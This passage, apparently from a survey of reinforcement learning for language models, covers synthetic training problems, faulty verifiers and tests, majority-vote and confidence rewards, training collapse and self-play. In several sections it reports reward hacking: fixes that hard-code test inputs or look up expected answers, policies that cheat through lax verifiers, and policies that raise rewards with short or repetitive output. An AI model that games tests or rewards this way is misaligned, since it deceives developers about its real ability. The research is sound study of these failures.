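1. The policy trains on an initial set of problems. The program marks a problem as a weakness if the policy never solved it in at least half of its attempts in any pass and its accuracy was falling.
2. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, extracts the mathematical concepts behind these problems, and the program recombines related concepts within each topic.
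3. The same model writes new questions from the combinations. Two models rate every question for accuracy and solvability, and the program drops any question with a bad rating.
4. A model trained for mathematical reasoning answers each question several times. Its most common answer becomes the reference answer if at least half of the responses agree.
5. The policy attempts the questions, and the program keeps those with a pass rate in a middle range, such as 25% to 75%.

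If N is the total number of concept combinations and F_d is the failure rate in topic d, the topic's share is

N_d = N · F_d / Σ F

where the sum runs over all topics. With failure rates of 30% in geometry, 15% in algebra and 5% in counting, geometry would get 60% of the new material, algebra 30% and counting 10%.

Liang and colleagues generated 40,000 problems for each model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these together with the 12,000 MATH problems they had started with, and compared this with training for the same number of extra steps on MATH alone. The average score over eight mathematics benchmarks was 56.7% with the new problems and 46.7% without them. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.7.

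The 10-point figure depends heavily on three small competition sets, two of which have only 30 questions each. On the five larger benchmarks, the gain was 5.6 points, which is still substantial. However, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of targeting weaknesses from that of having 40,000 more problems, and it doesn't test transfer to other subjects.

Agreement among responses is also weaker evidence than an answer key, but the final difficulty filter removes many wrong reference answers by accident. If the policy never gives the wrong reference answer, its measured pass rate is zero and the filter removes the problem. The wrong reference answers that remain are mostly ones the policy also gives. In the experiments on a single problem, a wrong reference answer did more damage when the model already gave it occasionally than when the model never gave it.

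### Tasks made from ordinary text

Web pages and textbooks contain far more knowledge than any collection of exam questions. Nemotron-CrossThink, a method from NVIDIA, turns material from many subjects into multiple-choice and short-answer questions whose answers a simple program can check. Lu and colleagues instead remove a reasoning step from a passage, have a model write plausible but wrong alternatives, and train the policy to choose the original. Their small model's large gain in science came from training on these tasks.

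Multiple choice makes checking easy but rewards guessing. With four options, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. About 90% of its groups of eight rollouts then contain both successes and failures, so a filter that selects for mixed rewards would rate the question as ideal for training. Ten options reduce this to 57%. A "wrong" option written by a model may also be a reasonable continuation of the passage, in which case the question has two good answers but the verifier accepts only one.

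Other methods use the text itself as the answer key. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the policy reasons before it predicts the next token and earns a reward if the prediction matches the text. This requires no annotation, but an exact match accepts only the word the writer chose, when others would often work as well. After "the results were", for example, both "surprising" and "unexpected" might fit. In RLPT, the policy predicts a longer passage, and a judge model compares its meaning with the original. This allows different wording but makes the reward depend on the judge.

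RLP, another method from NVIDIA, avoids a verdict of right or wrong. It measures how much a piece of reasoning z helps the model predict the next token y after the text x:

r = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or about +0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Every position in a document can supply such a reward. However, the reward depends on how well the policy predicts the text, so an error in the source counts as a correct answer.

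### Software and agent environments

Programming tasks for agents need a working copy of the software, tests and a description of the problem. SWE-smith creates such tasks by inserting bugs into open-source projects. Undoing the bug gives the reference fix, and a model writes the description. R2E-Gym starts from real changes that programmers made to their projects. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes how SWE-smith's developers released 5,016 recorded attempts that had passed the tests. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The tests determined which attempts the model learned from, so a faulty test would have affected the model much as a faulty reward would.

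For tasks outside programming, a verifier can inspect the state the agent leaves behind. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained agents in AppWorld, which simulates ten apps, including Gmail and Spotify. An agent that passes three of four checks on its response and the final state of the apps earns a training reward of 0.75. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and developers would like to generate more automatically. Yu and colleagues describe WebRL, which generates new web-browsing tasks based on those the model has failed.

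*Witness* (2026) generates whole puzzle games from a rule described in words. Its program accepts a rule only if removing that rule makes more solutions valid, which confirms that the rule has an effect. The program also discards levels that random moves solve too often or that the simple strategies it tests can solve without knowing the rule. Otherwise, an agent could collect the reward without learning what the level was meant to teach.

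An environment can fail in more ways than a question with an answer, because the agent can explore the files around the task. During training for *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, even though they had already audited the environments. In SWE-Gym, a public set of programming tasks, the project's version history contained the real fix. Another coding environment had reference solutions on a separate branch, and SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Some R2E-Gym problems had no problem statement.

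### Faulty puzzles and answer keys

Even simple puzzle generators can contain serious errors. Xu and colleagues examined Enigmata before training on it and found defects in the verifiers for 13 of its 36 puzzle families, and other faults in the puzzles and instructions.

| Puzzle | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-puzzle | 3,070 of 6,024 boards were unsolvable | Always answering "no solution" earned about half the score |
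| Magic square | The verifier rejected negative numbers | It rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers |
| Hamiltonian path | The verifier never accepted "no path" | A correct answer could earn nothing |
| Countdown | The instructions banned fractions and negative numbers along the way | 27.2% of reference solutions broke the rule |
| Countdown and the 24 game | The verifier accepted forbidden operators | The policy could cheat |
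| Function induction | The examples fitted more than one function | 499 puzzles had no unique answer |

The fifteen-puzzle fault came from two sign errors in the solvability test. Xu and colleagues replaced the bad boards by working backwards from the solved position. They also removed the crosswords, because only 2.8% of those in the training data had solutions made entirely of real words. Such errors are dangerous because a generator repeats them in thousands of puzzles, but fixing one line of code can correct every affected puzzle.

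When models write the verifiers, those verifiers need checking too. *AutoLogi* (2025), which has models such as GPT-4 write logic puzzles and the programs that check them, found errors in about 3% of the checks. Human answer keys also contain errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, were wrong. The survey concludes that whether a verifier mostly accepts bad answers or mostly rejects good ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Ordinary test suites tend to be too lenient, while tests written by models tend to reject correct code.

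### Tests written by models

Their evidence about model-written tests comes from Rajan's audit, which reported that 61.9% of such tests were defective. Rajan selected 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose existing tests seemed too weak. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote additional tests, each intended to catch a particular wrong fix that the old tests had let through. Rajan then ran each of the 111 new tests on the reference fix for its task, which should have passed. The reference fixes passed 40 tests and failed 65. The other six tests gave no result and were excluded, so the 61.9% is 65 out of 105.

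The audit covers one run with a 2025 model on a few tasks from two software projects, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. In six bad tests that Rajan examined from another run, the faults were ordinary mistakes, including a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Rajan also cites a study, SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct fixes and rejected incorrect ones.

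Running each new test on a known correct solution catches this kind of fault quickly, but it doesn't show that the test detects anything. Rajan had a model judge the tests from a run without this safeguard. The model judged that the tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running them on the wrong fixes confirmed only one repair. The first version of Rajan's paper reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, a figure Rajan withdrew after running the tests. Gupta and Joshi repeat the withdrawn figure.

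Rajan also looked for wrong fixes among attempts that developers had already selected for training because they passed the tests. Models judged 60 of 873 attempts from SWE-smith (6.9%) to be wrong, along with 5.4% of those in R2E-Gym's data and 2.3% of a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Based on a second model's review of the SWE-smith cases, the rate there would be between 6.4% and 10.5%. One wrong fix contained a special case for the exact input in the test. Another checked for the test's random numbers and looked up the expected answers in a table. In 15 further SWE-smith cases, the reference fix didn't match the written description, and the attempt followed the description more closely.

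A wider search brought the number of wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's data to 324. For 290 of them, Rajan used a model to write a test that accepts the reference fix and rejects the wrong one, and confirmed both results by running the code.

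## Rewards taken from the model's own answers

The training program calculates an intrinsic reward from the policy's own output, so a developer can train on questions that nobody has answered. Generated problems, by contrast, still need a program to compute the answer or a model to write tests for it. The method relies on a model being more likely to be right when its attempts agree or when it is confident. But models are often confidently wrong, and a confident wrong answer can receive as high a reward as a confident right one.

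### Agreement and confidence

Agreement rewards compare several rollouts on the same problem. The simplest is a majority vote. The program extracts the final answers a_1, …, a_N, takes the most common one as the pseudo-label â, and sets

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise

"Majority" is a loose term here, because the winning answer may have far fewer than half of the votes.

Confidence rewards use the probabilities behind a single rollout. One version favours low entropy, averaged over the T tokens of the response:

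r = −(1/T) Σ_t H_t

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position t. Another version, self-certainty, measures how far that distribution is from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

r = (1/T) Σ_t KL( U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t) )

With a vocabulary of four equally likely tokens, the entropy reward is −2 bits and self-certainty is 0. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the rewards are −1.36 and 0.62. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01, they are −0.24 and 2.99. Both rewards rise as the policy becomes more certain, whether or not its most likely token is a good choice.

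Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. Confidence rewards work on any text, but researchers disagree about whether to lower or raise the model's entropy. Yu and colleagues describe researchers who lower it because they think pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and most errors come from indecision. Others reward higher entropy relative to the old policy, so that training doesn't settle too early on one approach.

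### Majority votes on test questions

The best-known voting method is test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *TTRL* trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The policy generates 64 rollouts per question, all of which count toward the vote, and GRPO trains on 32 of them. The table shows accuracy before and after training on each benchmark separately.

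| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

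Some of TTRL's gains probably come from the same repair work seen in the single-problem experiments, where rewarding any readable answer produced most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain on MATH500. TTRL cut that model's average response to the easiest MATH500 questions from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072, so the untrained model was presumably often cut off. Qwen3-8B's 20-point gain on AIME is harder to explain this way, because the model had already been through extensive post-training. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 with the true answers, it did only slightly better than with votes.

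On AIME 2024, a hard benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. For example, suppose the right answer is 204 and eight rollouts give 72, 72, 204, 15, 90, 118, 33 and 360. The vote selects 72, so both 72s wrongly get a reward of 1 and 204 wrongly gets 0. The other five answers correctly get 0, so five of the eight rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". More rewards are correct when the wrong answers are more scattered, and the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

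The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model solved about 13% of these questions per attempt. A reward that was always 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The reward can also reinforce wrong answers. In the example, GRPO gives each 72 an advantage of +1.73 and gives 204, the correct answer, the same −0.58 as the other answers that lost the vote, so the update makes 72 more likely and 204 less likely. The useful learning must come mostly from questions where the vote is right, and from whatever carries over from them to the other questions.

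### The sharpening argument

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* sets out what happens when a policy trains on its own votes again and again. For a fixed reward, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π is the policy before the update and serves as the reference model. A majority-vote reward is 1 for every response that ends in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has total probability p, an ideal update changes it to

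p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which multiplies its odds by e^(1/β).

Suppose β is 1 and the policy gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.45, the right answer with probability 0.35, and other answers with probability 0.20. One ideal update raises the wrong answer to 0.69 and lowers the right one to 0.20. A second brings them to about 0.86 and 0.09. If the right answer had started at 0.45, it would have reached 0.86 instead. The researchers call this process sharpening because training amplifies whichever answer is already most likely.

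The paper proves that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 under two assumptions. The most common answer must stay the same throughout training, which is reasonable for a single problem with many rollouts. Each update must also raise that answer's probability by at least a fixed fraction of the ideal step. If every step is ideal, the total probability of the other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) with each update, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This factor is about 0.37 when β is 1. The paper's experiments used no KL penalty by default, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

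In a direct test on four MATH problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step, the majority answer's probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. The researchers also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its most likely response changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three of them.

Zuo and colleagues found that a model can do better after training than its original majority vote, which sharpening alone could not achieve. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-attempt accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its initial majority vote among 16 rollouts. Majority answers must therefore have changed on many questions, contrary to the first assumption. The theorem treats each problem in isolation, but all the problems share one set of parameters, so training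 on questions with a correct majority can improve steps that other questions need.

Majority-vote training can also do damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite results pooled over three models, in which the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

### Early gains, then collapse

In the March 2026 experiments, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 mathematics problems from *DAPO*, one with the true answers and the other with majority votes among eight rollouts. The copy trained on majority votes at first matched or beat the other on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps.

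The researchers varied the temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch, across five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With majority voting, 32 rollouts per problem led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. A bigger vote identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably, so it sharpens the policy faster. If noisy votes were the problem, more rollouts should have delayed collapse. Updating after every problem, instead of once per batch of 64, led to collapse within 20 steps because most of the rewards came from an outdated policy. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

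A final run combined the most stable settings and still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The researchers consider this a fundamental limit of intrinsic rewards. This run used one small model and one collection of problems, so the 1,000-step figure is unlikely to apply elsewhere. However, other groups have reported the same rise and fall.

The five rewards failed in different ways.

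| Reward | A way to raise it without being right | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Give the same answer every time | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Make every token choice more certain | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Write less | Very short responses |
| Average entropy per token | Repeat predictable text | Repetition |
| Average log-probability per token | Repeat predictable text | Repetition |

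Using the probability of a whole response as the reward favors short responses, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a response of ten tokens scores 0.90 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.37. Averaging per token removes this bias but favors repetition, because a phrase that the model has already repeated several times is very easy to predict. Majority voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer.

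### Why small problem sets hold up

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of problems. The researchers drew random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems and trained on each for 600 steps with majority votes. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed, while the 512-problem runs always did.

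Their explanation is that a policy can fit a few problems through small, local changes to its parameters, whereas a large set requires it to change its general behaviour. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence from the original model, which reached only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A lack of updates probably also contributes. Once all eight rollouts on a problem agree, their rewards have no variance and the group produces no update. With 32 problems, the policy quickly reached near-complete agreement, so training nearly stopped.

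Wrong majority votes alone don't cause collapse when the training set is small. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. However, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that majority-vote training deteriorated after early gains but stayed stable without the wrong pseudo-labels. Wrong labels therefore seem necessary for collapse but not sufficient.

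Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical reason why the number of problems matters. In this model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i affects only that problem and v affects all of them. The shared part could be a preference for a certain number or format, and λ sets its strength. With three rollouts per vote, the average push that training gives to z_i is proportional to

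F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push is zero at 50%, favours whichever answer is ahead, peaks when that answer has a probability of about 79%, and fades towards 100%.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so that their pushes on v cancel. If chance then shifts all of them slightly towards +, the problems leaning towards + become more confident and push harder, while those leaning towards − become less confident and push less. The shift therefore grows as long as most problems are below 79%. Above that level, the effect reverses and the shift fades. Each of the N problems receives only 1/N of the training, so problems in a larger set stay in the uncertain range for longer, but the shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With enough problems, the shift outweighs the individual preferences and the policy gives every problem the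 same answer.

In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in at about

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · ln(F_max / F_0))

problems, where F_max is the peak push, about 0.096, and F_0 is the push at the policy's initial confidence. If λ is 0.1, for instance, a policy that starts out 60% confident in its preferred answers collapses with more than about 370 problems. One that starts at 70% can handle about 1,900, and one that starts above 79% doesn't collapse at all.

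Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, the theory's predictions from the network's initial state underestimated collapse and were right no more often than always predicting collapse would be.

Larger models do reach the outcome the theory predicts. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the different final answers in each training batch. As accuracy collapsed, the count fell until the model gave the same answer to every problem, even across batches.

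### Collapse as a forecast of trainability

Models differ in how long they last. With majority votes on the 17,000 problems, almost none of Llama-3.1-8B's rewards were correct by step 40, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes using this difference to decide which models are worth training with true answers. The measure, called the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. (When every rollout agrees on a wrong answer, every reward is wrong.)

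Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning. The timing of collapse predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Settings chosen to speed up collapse kept the test short, and the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on the full collection with true answers.

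The researchers say that their measure needs no reference answers, but its definition seems to require them. A reward counts as correct only if it matches the reward that the true answer would have given, so a developer needs true answers to detect the collapse, though not to train. Counting the different answers in each batch might work instead. Seven models are also a small sample for a claim about prediction.

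### Training at test time

The size effect makes test-time training the most natural use for these rewards. In that setting, the set of questions is small, the developer cares mainly about those questions, and training can end once the policy has settled. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the vote reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose.

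This method uses a lot of computation to answer questions. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024 with 64 rollouts per question in each pass, or about 5,100 rollouts for each of its 30 questions. A majority vote without training needs only 64. After training, single attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 64 on every benchmark they tried. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary benchmark results, because the model was trained on the test questions.

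Later evidence is less reassuring about safety. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on six test sets and reported accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget. Measuring at the end is fair because a developer without answers can't see when accuracy starts to decline. Their results for TTRL and for RENT, a method that rewards low entropy, are below.

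| Method | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL (majority vote) | 23 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| RENT (entropy) | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Two of TTRL's three collapses happened on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, with models that had solved fewer than 1% of them beforehand. A small question set evidently doesn't prevent collapse when the model has almost no correct answers to reinforce. TTRL also lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, though the researchers didn't count that run as a collapse.

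Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a wrong vote. The policy may be more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one, or the right answer may be the most likely but lose the vote by chance. More rollouts make the second kind of error less frequent but the first kind more frequent. If a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, the vote is wrong 73% of the time with nine rollouts and about 95% of the time with 65.

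The paper's method deals only with the bad luck. It trains on pairs of rollouts, one that agrees with the selected answer and one that doesn't. When the vote was close, it gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks in the chosen order, which makes the updates smaller. It did at least as well as the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 cases, although in two of those every method collapsed.

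### Attempts to delay collapse

Ye and colleagues attribute collapse to the answer tokens. A policy can raise its reward by making a popular answer more likely without changing its reasoning. Their method, OM-GRPO, excludes the tokens of the final boxed answer from the update, so the reward acts only on the reasoning and formatting. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with the share of rollouts that gave the same answer. With eight rollouts, an answer given by three gets a reward of 0.375, and one given by two gets 0.25. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a majority vote discards useful information, since the correct answer is often in the minority.

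To get more votes with little extra compute, OM-GRPO shows the model two of its own solutions at a time and asks for a short final answer. These extra answers count in the vote, but the model doesn't train on them. Ye and colleagues trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
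| No training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| True answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Self-certainty | 29.8% | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| Entropy | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

OM-GRPO scored within a point of training on true answers, and it beat majority voting by 4.24 points in test-time training. For the methods that collapsed, the table shows the best saved version, which the researchers chose using a validation set with answers. Without this selection, the older methods would score much lower. Gupta and Joshi note that in one majority-vote run, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

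The mask is incomplete because worked solutions usually state the result before boxing it, and those earlier tokens still receive the reward. OM-GRPO's training curves stayed stable, but it is unclear whether they would remain so in much longer runs.

Other methods adjust how much weight the policy's votes carry. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to identify answers that are probably wrong. It also describes RESTRAIN, which gives partial credit to several answers and penalises low-confidence responses, and SPINE, which updates only the tokens where the policy was uncertain. Another method measures confidence with a frozen copy of the model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer by about step 100. A scorer that changed with the policy kept working for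 150 steps, but failed in longer runs elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods without an outside signal delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is consistently wrong. Systems in which a model also writes its own problems often depend on the same votes.

A little outside checking helps a lot. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes round after round until a check with an outside tool demotes it. Only 25% to 39% of the tool's approvals were correct, but Gupta and Joshi report that weighting the votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Throwing out every rollout that the tool rejected made results worse. In another system they describe, a majority answer has to pass a formal proof check in the language Lean. Averaged over nine benchmarks, three models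 trained this way scored about the same as models trained on true answers, with 35.40 against 35.56 in one case. Providing true answers for a well-chosen fifth of the problems can also prevent collapse.

### Asking the model to check its work

A model can also judge its own answers one at a time instead of counting votes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tests this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 34, one solution is 4 × 7 + 6. A solution takes trial and error to find but only one line of arithmetic to check. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and was then asked in a second prompt whether it was correct, and the yes-or-no answer became the reward.

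Both models reached higher accuracy this way than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dipped as the policy began to find wrong solutions that the checker accepted. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, and true accuracy rose throughout. The researchers attribute the recovery to the gap in difficulty between solving and checking. That gap is unusually wide in Countdown, and a short program could have checked every answer perfectly, so the experiment is a best case for the idea.

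The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% and rose past 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model improved with only one of them, and a developer would need some puzzles with trusted answers to find out which prompt works.

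## Models that write their own training problems

Majority votes and confidence scores remove the need for reference answers, but a developer still has to supply the questions. In self-play, the model writes the questions as a proposer and attempts them as a solver, and reinforcement learning can train both roles. Unlike a fixed puzzle generator, a proposer can change its questions as the solver improves.

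The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go define the legal moves and determine who wins. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that questions in ordinary language have no such rules. A proposer can earn its reward with questions that confuse the solver without being hard in any useful sense.

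### The proposer and solver loop

The details differ between systems, but a round usually runs as follows.

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, sometimes after seeing examples of earlier ones.
2. The solver attempts each task several times. The proposer earns the most for tasks that the solver finds difficult but not impossible.
3. A program decides which tasks to admit to the training pool. It may run the code in a task, or count how many of the solver's answers agree.
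4. The solver trains on the admitted tasks and earns a reward when its answer matches the reference answer or pseudo-label.
5. The program updates the proposer and the solver, either together or in turns, and the next round begins.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles and gets the answers from a Python interpreter. Each task combines a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 12, or write the program from a short description and some examples. Any input that gives 12 counts as correct, including [6]. When the solver writes a program, it sees only half of the examples, and its program must also work on the hidden half.

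For tasks about inputs and outputs, the proposer writes the program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. The system rejects a program that crashes, uses a banned package or gives different outputs in two runs. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one it completes four times. The formula therefore favours tasks that are barely solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the expected reward at pass rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which peaks at a pass rate of about 26%.

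The model also loses half a point for a wrong but well-formed response and a whole point for a badly formatted one. A single update then trains both roles. The program computes advantages by comparing each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, instead of the average for one group of rollouts.

The table compares the results with those of models trained on tasks that people collected. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

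| Starting model | Training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 mathematics examples | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 coding examples | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

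The paper's main result is that the Coder version beat every earlier model of its size by at least 1.8 points. However, the runner-up started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and training that model on the 57,000 collected examples worked better than self-play. The gains in mathematics, of 10.9 and 15.2 points, are more impressive because the self-play tasks were all about code. Models trained on collected coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

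Larger Coder models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model by 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on collected problems brought it to 20.5.

Training the proposer contributed little. Zhao and colleagues' full method scored 46.8 overall, compared with 45.4 when they trained the ordinary Qwen model to solve tasks but only prompted it to write them. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the score to 43.8. Those tasks come with an instruction to write something different, so variety may have mattered more than the difficulty reward.

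### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the proposer write mathematics questions in words, which no interpreter can answer. They start with two copies of the same base model, one for each role, and train them in turns while the other stays fixed. The proposer's reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 2·|a − ½| − c)

where a is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one, and c is the share of the batch taken up by the question's group of similarly worded questions. A question with unusual wording earns close to 1 if five answers agree, 0.6 if three or seven do, and nothing if all ten do.

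The proposer then writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and uses the majority answer as the pseudo-label for training the solver. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers contradict the label, which can mean that the question is usefully hard, badly worded or labelled wrongly. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, a program has a definite output however hard it is.

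The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with further pretraining.

| Model | Before | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the first model's final score as 49.1. Training the proposer accounts for most of that model's gain, but only about a third of the larger Qwen model's gain.

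Qwen3-4B-Base scored 49.0 after GRPO on a labelled mathematics set, about the same as after self-play. When training on the labelled set followed two rounds of self-play, the model scored 51.3, though it scored only 49.6 when the training followed three rounds. Self-play may therefore be most useful as preparation for training on a small labelled set.

### Documents, search engines and software

Other systems use outside material so that the proposer doesn't depend only on what the model already knows. In SPICE, the model writes questions from retrieved documents. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes these documents as a text environment. They widen the range of subjects and give the proposer information that the solver may lack. But the method relies on documents that someone has already written, and an error in a document can become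 an error in an answer.

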